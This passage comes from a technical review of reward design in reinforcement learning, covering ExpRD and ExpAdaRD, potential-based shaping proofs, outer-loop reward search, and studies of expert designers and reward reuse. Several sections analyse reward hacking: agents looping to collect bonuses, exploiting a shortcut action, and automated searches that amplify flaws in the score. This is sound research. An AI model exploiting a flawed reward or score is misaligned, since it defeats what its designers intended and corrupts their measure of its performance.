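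The guaranteed share is at most 63%, when c is at its maximum of 1. It is only 2.5% if m/M is 0.1, κ is 0.5 and d equals D. The hinge loss doesn't meet the assumptions in general. Its slope changes abruptly when a shortfall reaches zero, so there is no finite M. The case for the greedy search therefore depends on the experiments.

### Room: six rewarded states instead of 49

The main test, Room, was a 7×7 grid divided into four rooms. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the far corner and then stepping right. With probability 0.1, it moved in a different direction from the one it chose. The agent used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95, a step size of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, and the results are averages over 40 runs.

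The hand-made reward covered five cells besides the goal: the four doorways and the centre of one room. In each, it gave 1 for an optimal action and −1 for any other action. The researchers also used the optimal values under this reward as potentials. The table, from Devidze, lists how many episodes each agent needed to reach 25%, 75% and 95% of the full expected task reward. The scores come from a variant of the formula that averages over states and horizons.

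| Training reward | States with rewards | Score | 25% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | never | never |
| ExpRD, same cells as hand-made | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, budget of 3 | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, budget of 5 | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| ExpRD, no limit | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
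| Potentials from the hand-made reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| Potentials from the optimal values | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

With rewards in six states, the agent needed 25 times fewer episodes to reach 95% than with the task reward. It still learned much more slowly than with the ideal potential-based reward, which took only 15 episodes. The sparse reward is therefore worth using only if the designer cares about readability.

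The agent with the hand-made reward never reached 75%. Devidze attributes this to "reward bugs", and the bug was probably a loop. If the agent never slipped, walking back and forth through a doorway forever would be worth about 10.3, more than the 10 available at the goal. ExpRD fixed the problem using the same five cells, although it still took 14,252 episodes to reach 95%. With only three cells, which it chose itself, ExpRD reached 95% in 1,514 episodes. The choice of cells made a large difference, even though the search also picked doorways.

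The designer's knowledge was more useful as a shaping potential. The values computed under the faulty hand-made reward still guided the agent in roughly the right direction, and potential-based shaping can't change the optimal policy, so the agent reached 95% after 146 episodes. But the shaped reward is non-zero in all 49 states, so it isn't sparse.

The score predicted learning speed fairly well, with some exceptions. The potentials from the hand-made reward worked better than expected from their score. The hand-made reward scored higher than the task reward, but only the task reward eventually led to good behaviour. Two rewards had the best possible score of 0, but one needed six times as many episodes as the other. This may be because the ideal potential-based reward is never positive, so it encourages the agent to try new actions, as a step penalty does. The score doesn't include this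 effect.

Devidze also tried five other forms of the score and two other sets of horizons in place of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The resulting rewards were still effective, so the results in Room don't depend on one particular formula.

### LineK: rewards for a continuous task

ExpRD solves an optimization problem with a variable for every state and action, so it can't handle large tasks directly. For these, Devidze groups similar states together, designs a reward for the simplified task, and gives each original state the reward of its group.

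The test used a simpler version of the LineK task from ExploRS, with a single key and a line from 0 to 1. Devidze divided the line into 20 segments, which makes 40 groups because the agent may or may not have the key. The Q-learning agent used a finer division into 200 states.

The agent didn't learn the task with the task reward, but it did with ExpRD's reward, even with a budget of five groups. That reward included a large bonus for picking up the key, which can't cause a loop because the agent can pick up the key only once. The reward also worked for an agent with 400 states and, somewhat less well, for a neural network that received the exact position and trained with REINFORCE. The last result is encouraging because ExpRD's constraints don't guarantee anything for a neural network. The results are learning curves without episode counts, so they can't be compared closely with those from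 Room.

Devidze proves that the agent loses little from grouping states that are similar enough, but the bound is very loose. With a maximum reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, if the transition probabilities of two states in a group differ by a total of just 0.01, the bound allows a loss of up to 380, even though the agent can't earn more than 10. The differences are much larger in LineK. A typical step is 0.075 long and a segment is 0.05 long, so agents at opposite ends of a segment usually land in different segments. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the method worked there.

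### Redesigning the reward as the learner improves

ExpRD designs the reward only once, so some of the few states it rewards may involve decisions the learner already gets right. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) introduced ExpAdaRD, in which the teacher observes the learner's current policy and keeps redesigning the reward to suit it.

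ExpAdaRD and LIRPG both evaluate a reward by how well the learner would do after one update. To measure this, LIRPG needs task rewards that the agent has already collected, whereas ExpAdaRD's teacher knows the target policy and can compute how good each action is. ExpAdaRD can therefore help a learner that has never reached the goal.

Calculating the learner's update for every candidate reward would be expensive, and the teacher may not know the learning algorithm. Devidze and colleagues therefore derive the meta-gradient for a simple imaginary learner, with much the same simplifications as in ExploRS. The result is the gradient of a simpler score. In the version they use in practice, which considers only immediate rewards, the score is

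Σ μ_T(s) μ_L(s) π(a|s)² [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] [R(s, a) − R̄(s)],

summed over states and actions. The factors μ_T(s) and μ_L(s) measure how often the target policy and the learner visit state s, and π is the learner's policy. A(s, a) is the long-run task value of action a compared with following the target policy, and R(s, a) is the new reward. A bar means the average over the learner's own choices in that state. The score is high if the reward favors actions that are better than what the learner usually does, in states that both policies visit.

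Suppose a state has two actions whose values differ by 1, and the learner picks the better one with probability p. If the reward favors the better action by D, that state contributes 2p²(1 − p)²D to the score, before weighting by how often the state is visited. This is 0.125D when the learner is undecided (p = 0.5), but only about 0.0002D when it almost always picks the worse action (p = 0.01). If every state has its own reward, this difference doesn't matter, because the teacher can choose the best reward for each one. But if several states have to share a reward, the reward chosen will mostly suit the states where the learner is undecided, and mistakes the learner makes confidently may go uncorrected.

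In the experiments, ExpAdaRD keeps the reward readable by making groups of states share reward values. In Room, Devidze and colleagues divided the grid into ten blocks and allowed one value per block and action, 40 in all. In LineK, a small decision tree sorted the states into five groups by features such as whether the agent has the key, leaving 15 values. The constraints also require every other action to fall short of the target action by at least as much as it does under the task reward.

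### Does adapting the reward help?

Devidze and colleagues prove that a learner reaches the target behaviour in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions. In each round, the teacher gives the maximum reward to actions better than the learner's average and the minimum to worse ones. The learner then chooses at random among the actions with the highest reward. In the worst case, each round eliminates one action, so four actions take three rounds.

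However, this theorem doesn't show an advantage of adapting the reward. It leaves out the constraints and the shared rewards, and the learner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A fixed reward that is high for the target action and low for all others would teach such a learner in one round.

The experiments are better evidence. The learners were tabular REINFORCE agents, and the settings for Room differed slightly from those in the ExpRD tests. Devidze and colleagues compared ExpAdaRD with the task reward, ExpRD, and a reward that met the constraints but didn't maximize any measure of informativeness. They tested both a single learner that started with random moves and a mixed group with five different starting policies. The mixed learners had a 50% chance of choosing a wrong action at various doorways in Room, and a 70% chance in various states in LineK.

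The agents learned fastest with ExpAdaRD in both tasks, averaged over 40 runs in Room and 30 in LineK. In Room, its advantage was larger for the mixed group, as expected if the advantage comes from adapting to the learner. The paper shows these results only as curves.

Part of ExpAdaRD's advantage over ExpRD may come from larger rewards rather than better-chosen ones. ExpAdaRD's score keeps rising as the rewards grow, while ExpRD's hinge loss stops improving once the gap reaches its original size. Devidze and colleagues observe that ExpAdaRD quickly assigns rewards of high magnitude. In REINFORCE, as in LIRPG, larger rewards act partly like a larger step size. Comparing the methods with all rewards on the same scale, or with the step size tuned for each method, would separate the two explanations.

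Adapting the reward also makes it harder to read. A person can read 15 numbers in a tree, but in the main experiments the teacher redesigned them every five episodes, which makes 40,000 versions over the 200,000 episodes for which the paper shows rewards in Room. Devidze also tried redesigning the reward every 100 or 1,000 episodes, which reduced the variation between runs without hurting overall performance. The longest interval would produce 200 versions.

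### Readable without being sparse

The blocks and trees in ExpAdaRD are a better approach to readability than counting states, because a single rule can cover many states. Devidze describes two older types of structured reward. A *reward machine*, introduced in 2018, divides a task into stages and uses a different reward in each. For example, a machine that records which doorways the agent has passed could give each doorway bonus only once. This would stop the agent from walking back and forth to collect bonuses, though a large bonus could still lead it to take a detour. The other type, from 2022, is a decision tree that a program fits to people's preferences and uses as the reward. Devidze points out that neither structure by itself guarantees fidelity or fast learning. A designer would therefore have to add constraints and a score like those in ExpRD.

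In Eureka and later systems, language models write reward programs that are also readable without being sparse, since one line of code can set the reward in every state. Searching for a good program takes many training runs. ExpRD avoids these runs, but only because it starts from a solution to the task.

### Who could use these methods?

Both methods need a model of the environment and a good policy for the task. According to Devidze and colleagues, though, the theorem for ExpAdaRD also holds with a weaker target policy, as long as always choosing the action with the highest value under that policy gives nearly optimal behaviour. Like other teacher-driven methods, both methods make the most sense for human learners, since a program could often just copy the policy.

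The experiments provide little evidence about human learners. The agents in Room started with no knowledge, and even with the best six-state reward they needed 822 episodes to reach 95%, far more practice than most students would tolerate. A student might understand the same reward after a few attempts, or might misread it. A teacher using ExpAdaRD would also have to estimate a student's policy from behaviour, since it can't be looked up. The researchers also didn't test whether people can read the rewards, for example by asking them to predict what an agent would do or to find a planted error.

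## Do rewards optimized for speed preserve the intended optimal policy?

ExpRD's constraints keep its rewards faithful to the task, but most methods for speeding up learning have no such constraints. How a method restricts the training reward determines which of four levels of assurance it gives the designer.

| Assurance | What the designer can count on | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Exact preservation | The training reward and the task reward have the same optimal policies | Potential-based shaping, including the rewards that ASR and LLM-ALSO choose from; the token rewards of Koo and colleagues, which keep each response's total |
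| Constrained design | Every policy that is optimal under the training reward is optimal for the task | ExpRD and ExpAdaRD; the linear program of Sowerby and colleagues and the smallest reward changes, if the target policy is optimal for the task |
| Outer-loop scoring | The trained agents did well on the task reward | PGRD, LIRPG, lifetime rewards, ExploRS, BiPaRS, BARFI, Reward Training Wheels, AutoRL, Eureka, RF-Agent, MLREF, ORSO |
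| None | Nothing | Hints and exploration bonuses added at a fixed weight; curiosity bonuses weighted by correlation |

Hints that fade on a schedule, as in MIRA, belong in the bottom row until they reach zero.

### Why potential-based shaping is exact

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, its shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

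The potential of every state in between appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum "telescopes" to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If it ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to physics, where the energy needed to move an object against a conservative force depends only on where it starts and ends.

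In the corridor example, a plain bonus of 0.1 for entering the bonus cell made walking in and out forever the best policy. If the cell instead has a potential of 0.1, the agent receives 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 on entering and loses 0.1 on leaving. Because the agent leaves one step later, discounting reduces that loss to 0.095, which cancels the gain from entering.

The proof shows that the shaped reward preserves the set of optimal policies and also how far every other policy falls short of the optimum. A policy that is 0.1 below the optimum under the shaped reward is also exactly 0.1 below it on the task, so an agent that has learned imperfectly is no worse than it appears. The course notes *Reward Shaping* make this point and credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, 24 years before Ng, Harada and Russell.

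The condition on final states is easy to violate when a program learns the potential. Suppose a near goal gives a reward of 0.6 and a far goal gives 1, with no discounting. If a network assigns the near goal a potential of 0.5 and the far goal 0, the near goal's value rises to 1.1 and the optimal policy switches to the near goal. Bahrpeyma cites a 2017 analysis of this error by Grześ and advises designers to set the final potentials to zero explicitly.

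In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that is not potential-based changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of environment and task reward, "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping is still the only form guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies if the designer knows which moves are impossible but nothing else about the environment. Their proof requires only that, where a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

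In a particular, known environment, many rewards that aren't potential-based also preserve the optimal policy. For example, in the two-action task used for LIRPG, a bonus of 0.5 for the good action isn't potential-based, but the good action stays optimal. Constrained design makes use of this wider set of rewards.

### What exactness costs in speed

A reward that can't change the ranking of policies can help only by changing how the agent learns. For Q-learning, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that it does so in a very limited way. Compare an agent that starts with the table Q and receives shaping rewards with another that starts with Q(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives none. After the same step, the unshaped agent's error is

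r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move outside the maximum. The error is then

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is exactly the shaped agent's error. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and after every update they still differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so agents that choose greedily, ε-greedily or by softmax behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of states should simply write the potential into it at the start.

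In Devidze's Room, using the optimal values as potentials cut the episodes needed to reach 95% from 20,570 to 15. By Wiewiora's result, starting the Q-table at those values would have done the same. Each action's entry would start at the value of the best action in that state, so none would be too low. A wrong move lowers its own entry the first time the agent tries it, so the agent has little left to learn. The speed-up comes from the knowledge in the potential, which the designer could have supplied without changing the reward.

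The same result explains why potentials that give no information about direction can affect learning so much. The constant potential in the corridor's step penalty is equivalent to starting every table entry at 1, at least as high as any true value, while the tiered potentials of Zhou and colleagues start the entries far too low. Low starting values can make the search for the goal exponentially long, as with the goal reward that Koenig and Simmons analysed. A terrible potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and course slides from Brown University (2024) therefore describe its damage as limited, but the agent may still never reach the goal.

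Policy gradient agents have even less to gain from potential-based shaping, which leaves their average update unchanged. By the telescoping argument, shaping changes the return from step t onward by −Φ(s_t). This doesn't depend on the action the agent then takes, so it cancels when the update is averaged over actions. Gupta and colleagues also proved that shaping can increase the update's variance.

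The two-action task shows both effects. The good action gives a reward of 1, the bad one gives 0, and the agent picks each with probability 0.5. The update is the return minus the potential, multiplied by 0.5 after the good action and by −0.5 after the bad one.

| Potential of the starting state | Update after the good action | Update after the bad action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
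| 0 (no shaping) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 (the current average return) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 (the best possible return) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |

The potential that is ideal for Q-learning doesn't help here. The potential that removes the noise is the agent's current average return, which a critic already estimates. A bad potential makes the variance 25 times as high.

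Shaping can still speed up policy gradient methods in practice, for two reasons this result doesn't cover. If the agent bootstraps from a critic, shaping changes the critic's effective starting values, much as in Q-learning. If a time limit cuts an episode short, the last state's potential may not be zero, so the agent gets some reward for ending near the goal. This can be very useful when the agent would otherwise get no reward, but the shaping terms then no longer cancel, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

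### What constrained design gives up

Constrained design allows rewards that change the average update, as long as every policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal for the task. Some policies that are optimal for the task may no longer be optimal under the new reward, but this rarely matters because the designer needs only one good policy.

A training reward can preserve the optimal policy and still understate how far a partly trained agent falls short on the task. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and −10 on the task. A training reward of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 keeps the required gap of 0.1 between the best action and the others. But an agent that always picks the third action is only 0.1 short of optimal under this reward and 11 short on the task. With potential-based shaping, the two shortfalls would be equal. ExpRD's informativeness score discourages such a reward because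 it compares every action's gap with the original one. The linear program of Sowerby and colleagues doesn't make this comparison and maximizes only the smallest margin.

The designer also computes the constraints from a model of the environment. If the model is wrong, the reward may satisfy every constraint and still favor the wrong policy.

### How a short training budget can favor the wrong goal

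Outer-loop methods don't restrict the reward's optimal policies. They train agents and keep a reward if the agents do well, so which rewards they keep depends on how long the agents train.

In the earlier example, the near goal is worth 0.6 and the far goal is worth 1. After a short training run on the task reward, an agent reaches the far goal 30% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, so it averages 0.3. Another candidate reward always leads the agent to the near goal, for a return of 0.6. After a longer run on the task reward, the agent reaches the far goal 90% of the time.

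| Training reward | Task score after a short run | Task score after a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reward that leads to the near goal | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The outer loop picks the near-goal reward if the runs are short and the task reward if they are long. The ranking flips when the success rate passes 60%. Both choices are correct by the designer's measure, since 0.6 is better than 0.3, but the reward chosen after short runs has the wrong optimal policy.

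Noise can also determine which reward the search selects. If the designer trains three agents on each candidate with short runs, at least two of the three trained on the task reward find the far goal in about 22% of searches. The search would then return this faithful reward by luck, although its true score is half that of its rival.

The conflict exists only because the agent learns to reach the far goal slowly with either candidate. Suppose the designer adds a third candidate, the task reward plus a potential that rises towards the far goal, and it raises the success rate in short runs to 95%. It then scores 0.95, beating the near-goal reward without changing the optimal policy. In general, if some reward in the set reliably leads the agent to optimal behaviour within the budget, no reward that leads to worse behaviour can beat it. A richer set of rewards therefore removes the conflict,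 provided the search can find the good ones. Finding them is harder in a larger set, and a gradient method that looks only one update ahead may miss them.

Even then, the score is evidence only about the trained agents, not about the reward's optimal policy. A plain bonus on the way to the far goal might lead every agent to the goal within a short run and score a perfect 1. The optimal policy under that reward could still be to circle through the bonus repeatedly, but the agents may not have trained long enough to discover it.

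A designer can combine the two approaches by searching only over potentials. Every candidate reward then has the right optimal policies, so the outer loop only needs to compare them on speed. This combination seems rare. Bahrpeyma classifies 21 methods that revise an added reward during training, and none of those that use measured task performance to choose the reward preserves the optimum exactly. In this classification, LIRPG, BiPaRS, BARFI and Eureka take the task into account but have no proof of preservation. Eureka also replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. ExploRS ranks slightly higher because it has a theorem for one family of tasks.

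Bahrpeyma says that the gap describes the papers reviewed, not the whole field, and that nothing rules out the combination in principle. LLM-ALSO comes close to filling the gap because it tests potential-based candidates in short trials. Koo and colleagues also come close by searching over ways to divide a fixed total reward among tokens.

However, restricting the search to potentials limits what it can change. For a tabular Q-learning agent, searching over potentials is equivalent to searching over initial Q-values, and for a basic policy gradient agent, the potential can only change the noise in the gradient estimates.

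### The case for an unfaithful reward

Fidelity concerns policies the agent might never reach. In Sorg's fishing grid, a reward with the wrong optimal policy led to better behaviour than the task's own reward when the agent's lifetime was short. Requiring a faithful reward there would have reduced task performance without any benefit within that lifetime.

A biased learning rule can have the same effect. Many agents reuse experience collected by an older policy and leave out most of the importance-sampling ratios that would correct for the difference. Gupta and colleagues show that a flexible enough training reward can make up for this. Suppose action A earns 0.3 and action B earns 1, the agent now picks each half the time, and 90% of its stored experience comes from A. Without a correction or a critic, the average update is

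0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = +0.085,

where a positive number makes A more likely. The task reward is perfectly faithful, and it pushes the agent towards the worse action. Multiplying each reward by the missing ratio gives 0.17 for A and 5 for B, and the update becomes −0.175, the correct value.

If 90% of the stored experience came from B instead, the same correction would give 1.5 for A and 0.56 for B. The training reward would then rank A, the worse action, above B and still produce the correct update. This reward would fail a test of fidelity, although it does what the designer needs at that point in training. It has to be recomputed continually because it stops being correct once the policy or the stored experience changes.

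These examples make a good case for outer-loop scoring when the designer will train one agent for a known time, test the policy and then train it no further. They don't show that an outer loop will find such rewards or give any reason to trust a bad hint that nobody has scored.

An agent can also use doubtful advice without making it part of the reward. According to Bahrpeyma, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), a method by Behboudian and colleagues, uses advice to influence which actions the agent tries and gradually reduces that influence to zero. Under the method's conditions, the agent converges to an optimal policy even if the advice was misleading.

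### Guarantees for rewards that change during training

The telescoping proof assumes a fixed potential, but many methods update theirs as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to changing potentials in 2012, with the shaping reward

F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s),

where Φ_old is the potential in force when the agent leaves s and Φ_new the one in force when it arrives in s′. The next step starts from Φ_new(s′), so the terms still cancel.

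Simply turning down the weight on a shaping reward breaks this pattern. Suppose a cell has a potential of 10, the discount factor is 0.95, and the weight drops from 1 to 0 just after the agent enters. The agent received 9.5 on entering. Leaving should subtract 10, but now it subtracts nothing, so the agent keeps the 9.5. If the schedule is predictable, the best policy is to be in a high-potential cell when the weight drops. Bahrpeyma explains that the weight has to be part of the potential. In this example, the agent would then lose the full 10 on its next step. Changing weights only between episodes also avoids the problem, because the terms then cancel within each episode. ASR and LLM-ALSO, which change potential-based rewards during training, need one of these precautions.

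When the potential depends on the learner itself, for example on its current value estimates, the extended theorem's guarantee applies to a larger decision problem whose states include the learner's memory and parameters. Bahrpeyma warns that this doesn't imply the same guarantee for the original task.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any advice into a changing potential by learning a second value function from it. They claimed that this preserved the optimal policies, but Behboudian and colleagues later disproved the claim. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), they showed that the method keeps the first action of an attempt optimal, but later actions may not be. Bahrpeyma adds that correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit in their tests.

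Exploration bonuses also change during training, shrinking as states become familiar, and they aren't potential-based. Bahrpeyma describes several ways to correct them. The method in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* lets the agent collect its bonuses, then subtracts their discounted total at the last step. This preserves the optimal policies in tasks of fixed length if no bonus depends on later actions. ADOPS, a 2025 method, corrects a bonus only where the agent's value estimates indicate that it would change which action is best. On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires long exploration, ADOPS kept the benefit of the bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. The guarantee for ADOPS depends on the agent settling into stable policies, which is hard to verify in advance.

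Replay buffers cause a different problem. Many agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, so the potential that produced a step's reward may have changed by the time the agent reuses the step. For example, two neighbouring cells may both have had a potential of 1 when the agent moved between them, but a potential of 2 when it replays that move.

| What the program does with the stored step | Shaping reward | Consequence |
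|---|---|---|
| Keeps both old potentials | 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05 | Matches the original experience, but a batch mixes rewards from many different potentials |
| Recomputes both | 0.95 × 2 − 2 = −0.10 | Valid shaping under the current potential, but the critic's target moves with every change |
| Recomputes only the arrival | 0.95 × 2 − 1 = +0.90 | The terms no longer cancel, and the agent receives a false bonus |

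Only the last option is an outright error. The other two are consistent with the mathematics of shaping, but they keep changing the critic's targets, and the theorems don't cover how that affects learning. A designer could update the potential rarely and empty the buffer each time, but this would discard experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options, so it isn't known which works best.

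Normalization can also undo the cancellation. Dividing all rewards by one fixed positive number is harmless, but many programs divide by a running estimate of the rewards' spread, so a shaping reward early in an episode may be scaled differently from the one that should cancel it. Programs that also subtract the average reward can change the task. With a penalty of 1 per step, for instance, subtracting the average leaves a reward of about 0, and the agent no longer gains anything by finishing sooner. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task reward and the shaping reward separately, and normalizing them separately where that makes sense.

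Even a change that is harmless in theory can affect a neural network. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 study in which Müller and Kudenko added a constant to the potential and measurably changed how well shaping worked. Wiewiora's result may explain this, since adding a constant to the potential has the same effect as adding one to the agent's starting values.

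## What happens when an optimized reward is reused, or the measure behind it is flawed?

A reward that scores well in the outer loop may still work badly with another learner or in another environment. The score itself can also be wrong if the designer's task reward differs from what they want. The search can then find a reward that scores well but produces bad behaviour.

### Rewards that suit one learner

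In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how much the ranking of rewards depends on the learner. They used a version of Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water grid world, with 200-step episodes and rewards that again consisted of four numbers. The task score counted the steps without hunger throughout training, so it favored rewards that agents learned from quickly.

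They trained Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes on each of 5,196 rewards, with ten runs per reward, and repeated this with other discount factors and step sizes. A second test compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards. The table shows how well the rankings matched, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

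| What changed | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (0.99, 0.8 or 0.5) | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Step size (0.25 or 0.05) | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Any other two of PPO, A2C, Q-learning and DDQN (a variant of DQN) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A tau of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on only about 56% of pairs. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Over 1,000 further runs, agents with this reward spent about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 13,000 at 0.99.

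Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because an average over ten runs is uncertain. Another reward first scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, it scored about 139,000 and 15,000 respectively, so the gap shrank by almost half but was still large.

The best reward differed between algorithms in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the comparison of PPO and A2C, where the task reward was the best of the 107 rewards for both algorithms.

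### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty. The designers of the ten best agents each earned a $10 bonus. Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task reward.

The researchers checked each submitted reward by using value iteration to compute its optimal policy, then comparing that policy's task score with that of the optimal policy for the task reward. Of the 30 rewards, 16 (53%) were invalid, meaning that they led to worse behaviour for at least some positions of food and water. 25 rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when the two were in opposite corners.

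One participant gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy under this reward was to stay hungry and avoid thirst. Most participants (83%) had set their rewards by comparing how good the states were. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, so that a small reward for a mediocre state can outweigh a large one that takes effort to reach.

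The study also looked for overfitting, in which a designer settles on a reward that suits one algorithm and does worse with others. The researchers took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, and trained DDQN, PPO and A2C, with standard settings, on every reward they had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant had abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

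The 68% figure is weaker evidence than the 53% figure. An earlier reward counted as better if it scored 20,000 higher over 5,000 episodes, a difference of only four steps without hunger per episode. Participants tried about four rewards each, and the researchers tested them all with three algorithms, so noise could easily produce some gaps of that size. Overfitting also matters only if someone uses the reward with another learner.

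In research, a benchmark whose reward suits one algorithm will make that algorithm look better than its rivals. Booth and colleagues therefore advise designers to define one reward that states the task and stays fixed, and a second that is a setting of the learner, like its step size, and can be tuned for each algorithm. They also suggest tuning the second reward together with the learner's other settings, since a reward chosen first may suit only the settings in use at the time.

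Their finding that rewards often fail in unfamiliar layouts supports an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not a complete statement of it. In its example, a designer sets rewards for the terrain a robot is likely to meet, but the robot then comes across lava. Because the designer didn't plan for lava, its reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it.

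### Scoring rewards in other environments

A designer who expects conditions to change can include other environments in the outer score. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* does this with a method called GERS. The agent trains in a single environment on

r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a),

where φ lists the normalized measurements of the robot's state and action, and ν contains one weight for each. The outer problem is to choose ν to maximize the average task return of the trained policy in 25 validation environments.

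The tasks used four simulated robots in MuJoCo. In the validation environments, two physical properties, such as the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of the floor, ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. GERS receives only the total return from each of these environments, so it can't compute a policy gradient there. This would suit a designer whose client will report scores but not share data.

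GERS searches with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a normal distribution and moves the distribution towards the best ones. The search ran for up to 100 rounds of 60 candidates each. Each candidate trained for 81,920 steps, starting from the best policy of the previous round. The table gives average returns in 100 new test environments, over five trials.

| Task | PPO, one training environment | PPO, all 26 environments | GERS |
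|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

The *generalization gap* is the difference between an agent's return in training and in new environments. On InvertedPendulum, returns in new environments fell short of the 1,000 maximum by 73, down from 473. The other tasks have no such maximum, and the paper shows their training returns only as curves. Compared with PPO trained in one environment, test returns rose by 169% on Hopper, 56% on HalfCheetah and 19% on Ant.

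Five trials per method were too few for any of these gains to be statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons. The smallest p-value the test can produce at that sample size is 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625.

A more serious problem is that GERS keeps the best of 60 policies in every round. Choosing policies by their validation returns could improve test returns even if the reward never changed, and the paper leaves a comparison with the same selection under a fixed reward to future work. The tests also used the policy from the search, not new agents trained on the final reward, so the results don't show that the reward itself can be reused.

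The search used up to about 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for PPO in one environment and 50 million for PPO in all 26. CMA-ES still didn't converge, and the researchers blame the short training runs. Partly trained agents gave a misleading ranking of the rewards, but longer runs could have made the agents overfit the training environment.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained new agents on a searched reward. The agent receives reward when it reduces one of four internal "needs" by seeing a new view, picking up or dropping an object, or opening or closing something. Metoyer searched for good reward settings with CMA-ES and with random search, testing 120 candidates each on two small grid worlds with keys and doors. The outer score was the average success rate during training, so it measured learning speed.

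On a third task, which the search had not used, the reward from CMA-ES raised this score from 0.004 with the task reward alone to 0.457, averaged over 20 runs. But only 4 of the 20 agents learned to solve the task reliably, whereas all 20 did with a hand-designed reward that singled out the key and the locked door. The searched reward therefore helped on a new task, but less than a reward designed with knowledge of that task.

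Metoyer then returned to one of the original tasks and added an action that the search had not included. This action set all the needs to zero, so the agent could immediately collect the reward it would otherwise have earned by exploring and using the key. The score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents reached with the task reward alone in a separate set of runs.

### Errors the outer loop corrects and errors it amplifies

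In the pole-balancing experiments with BiPaRS, the harmful hint was an error in the training reward that lowered the task score, so the outer loop could detect and reverse it. An outer loop can also detect the stalling that Shang and colleagues describe, because a stalled agent scores badly within its budget.

An error in the outer score leaves no such evidence. If the score overrates some behaviour, any reward that produces the behaviour looks good, and the search keeps it. A larger search makes this more likely. Suppose one candidate reward in 100 leads the agent to exploit a flaw in the score and get the top result. A designer who tries five rewards by hand has a 5% chance of including one, while a search that trains 400 agents, as a full run of Eureka can, has a 98% chance. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes the same argument about automated research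 and adds that spreading the candidates over more rounds need not help, because the risk depends on their total number.

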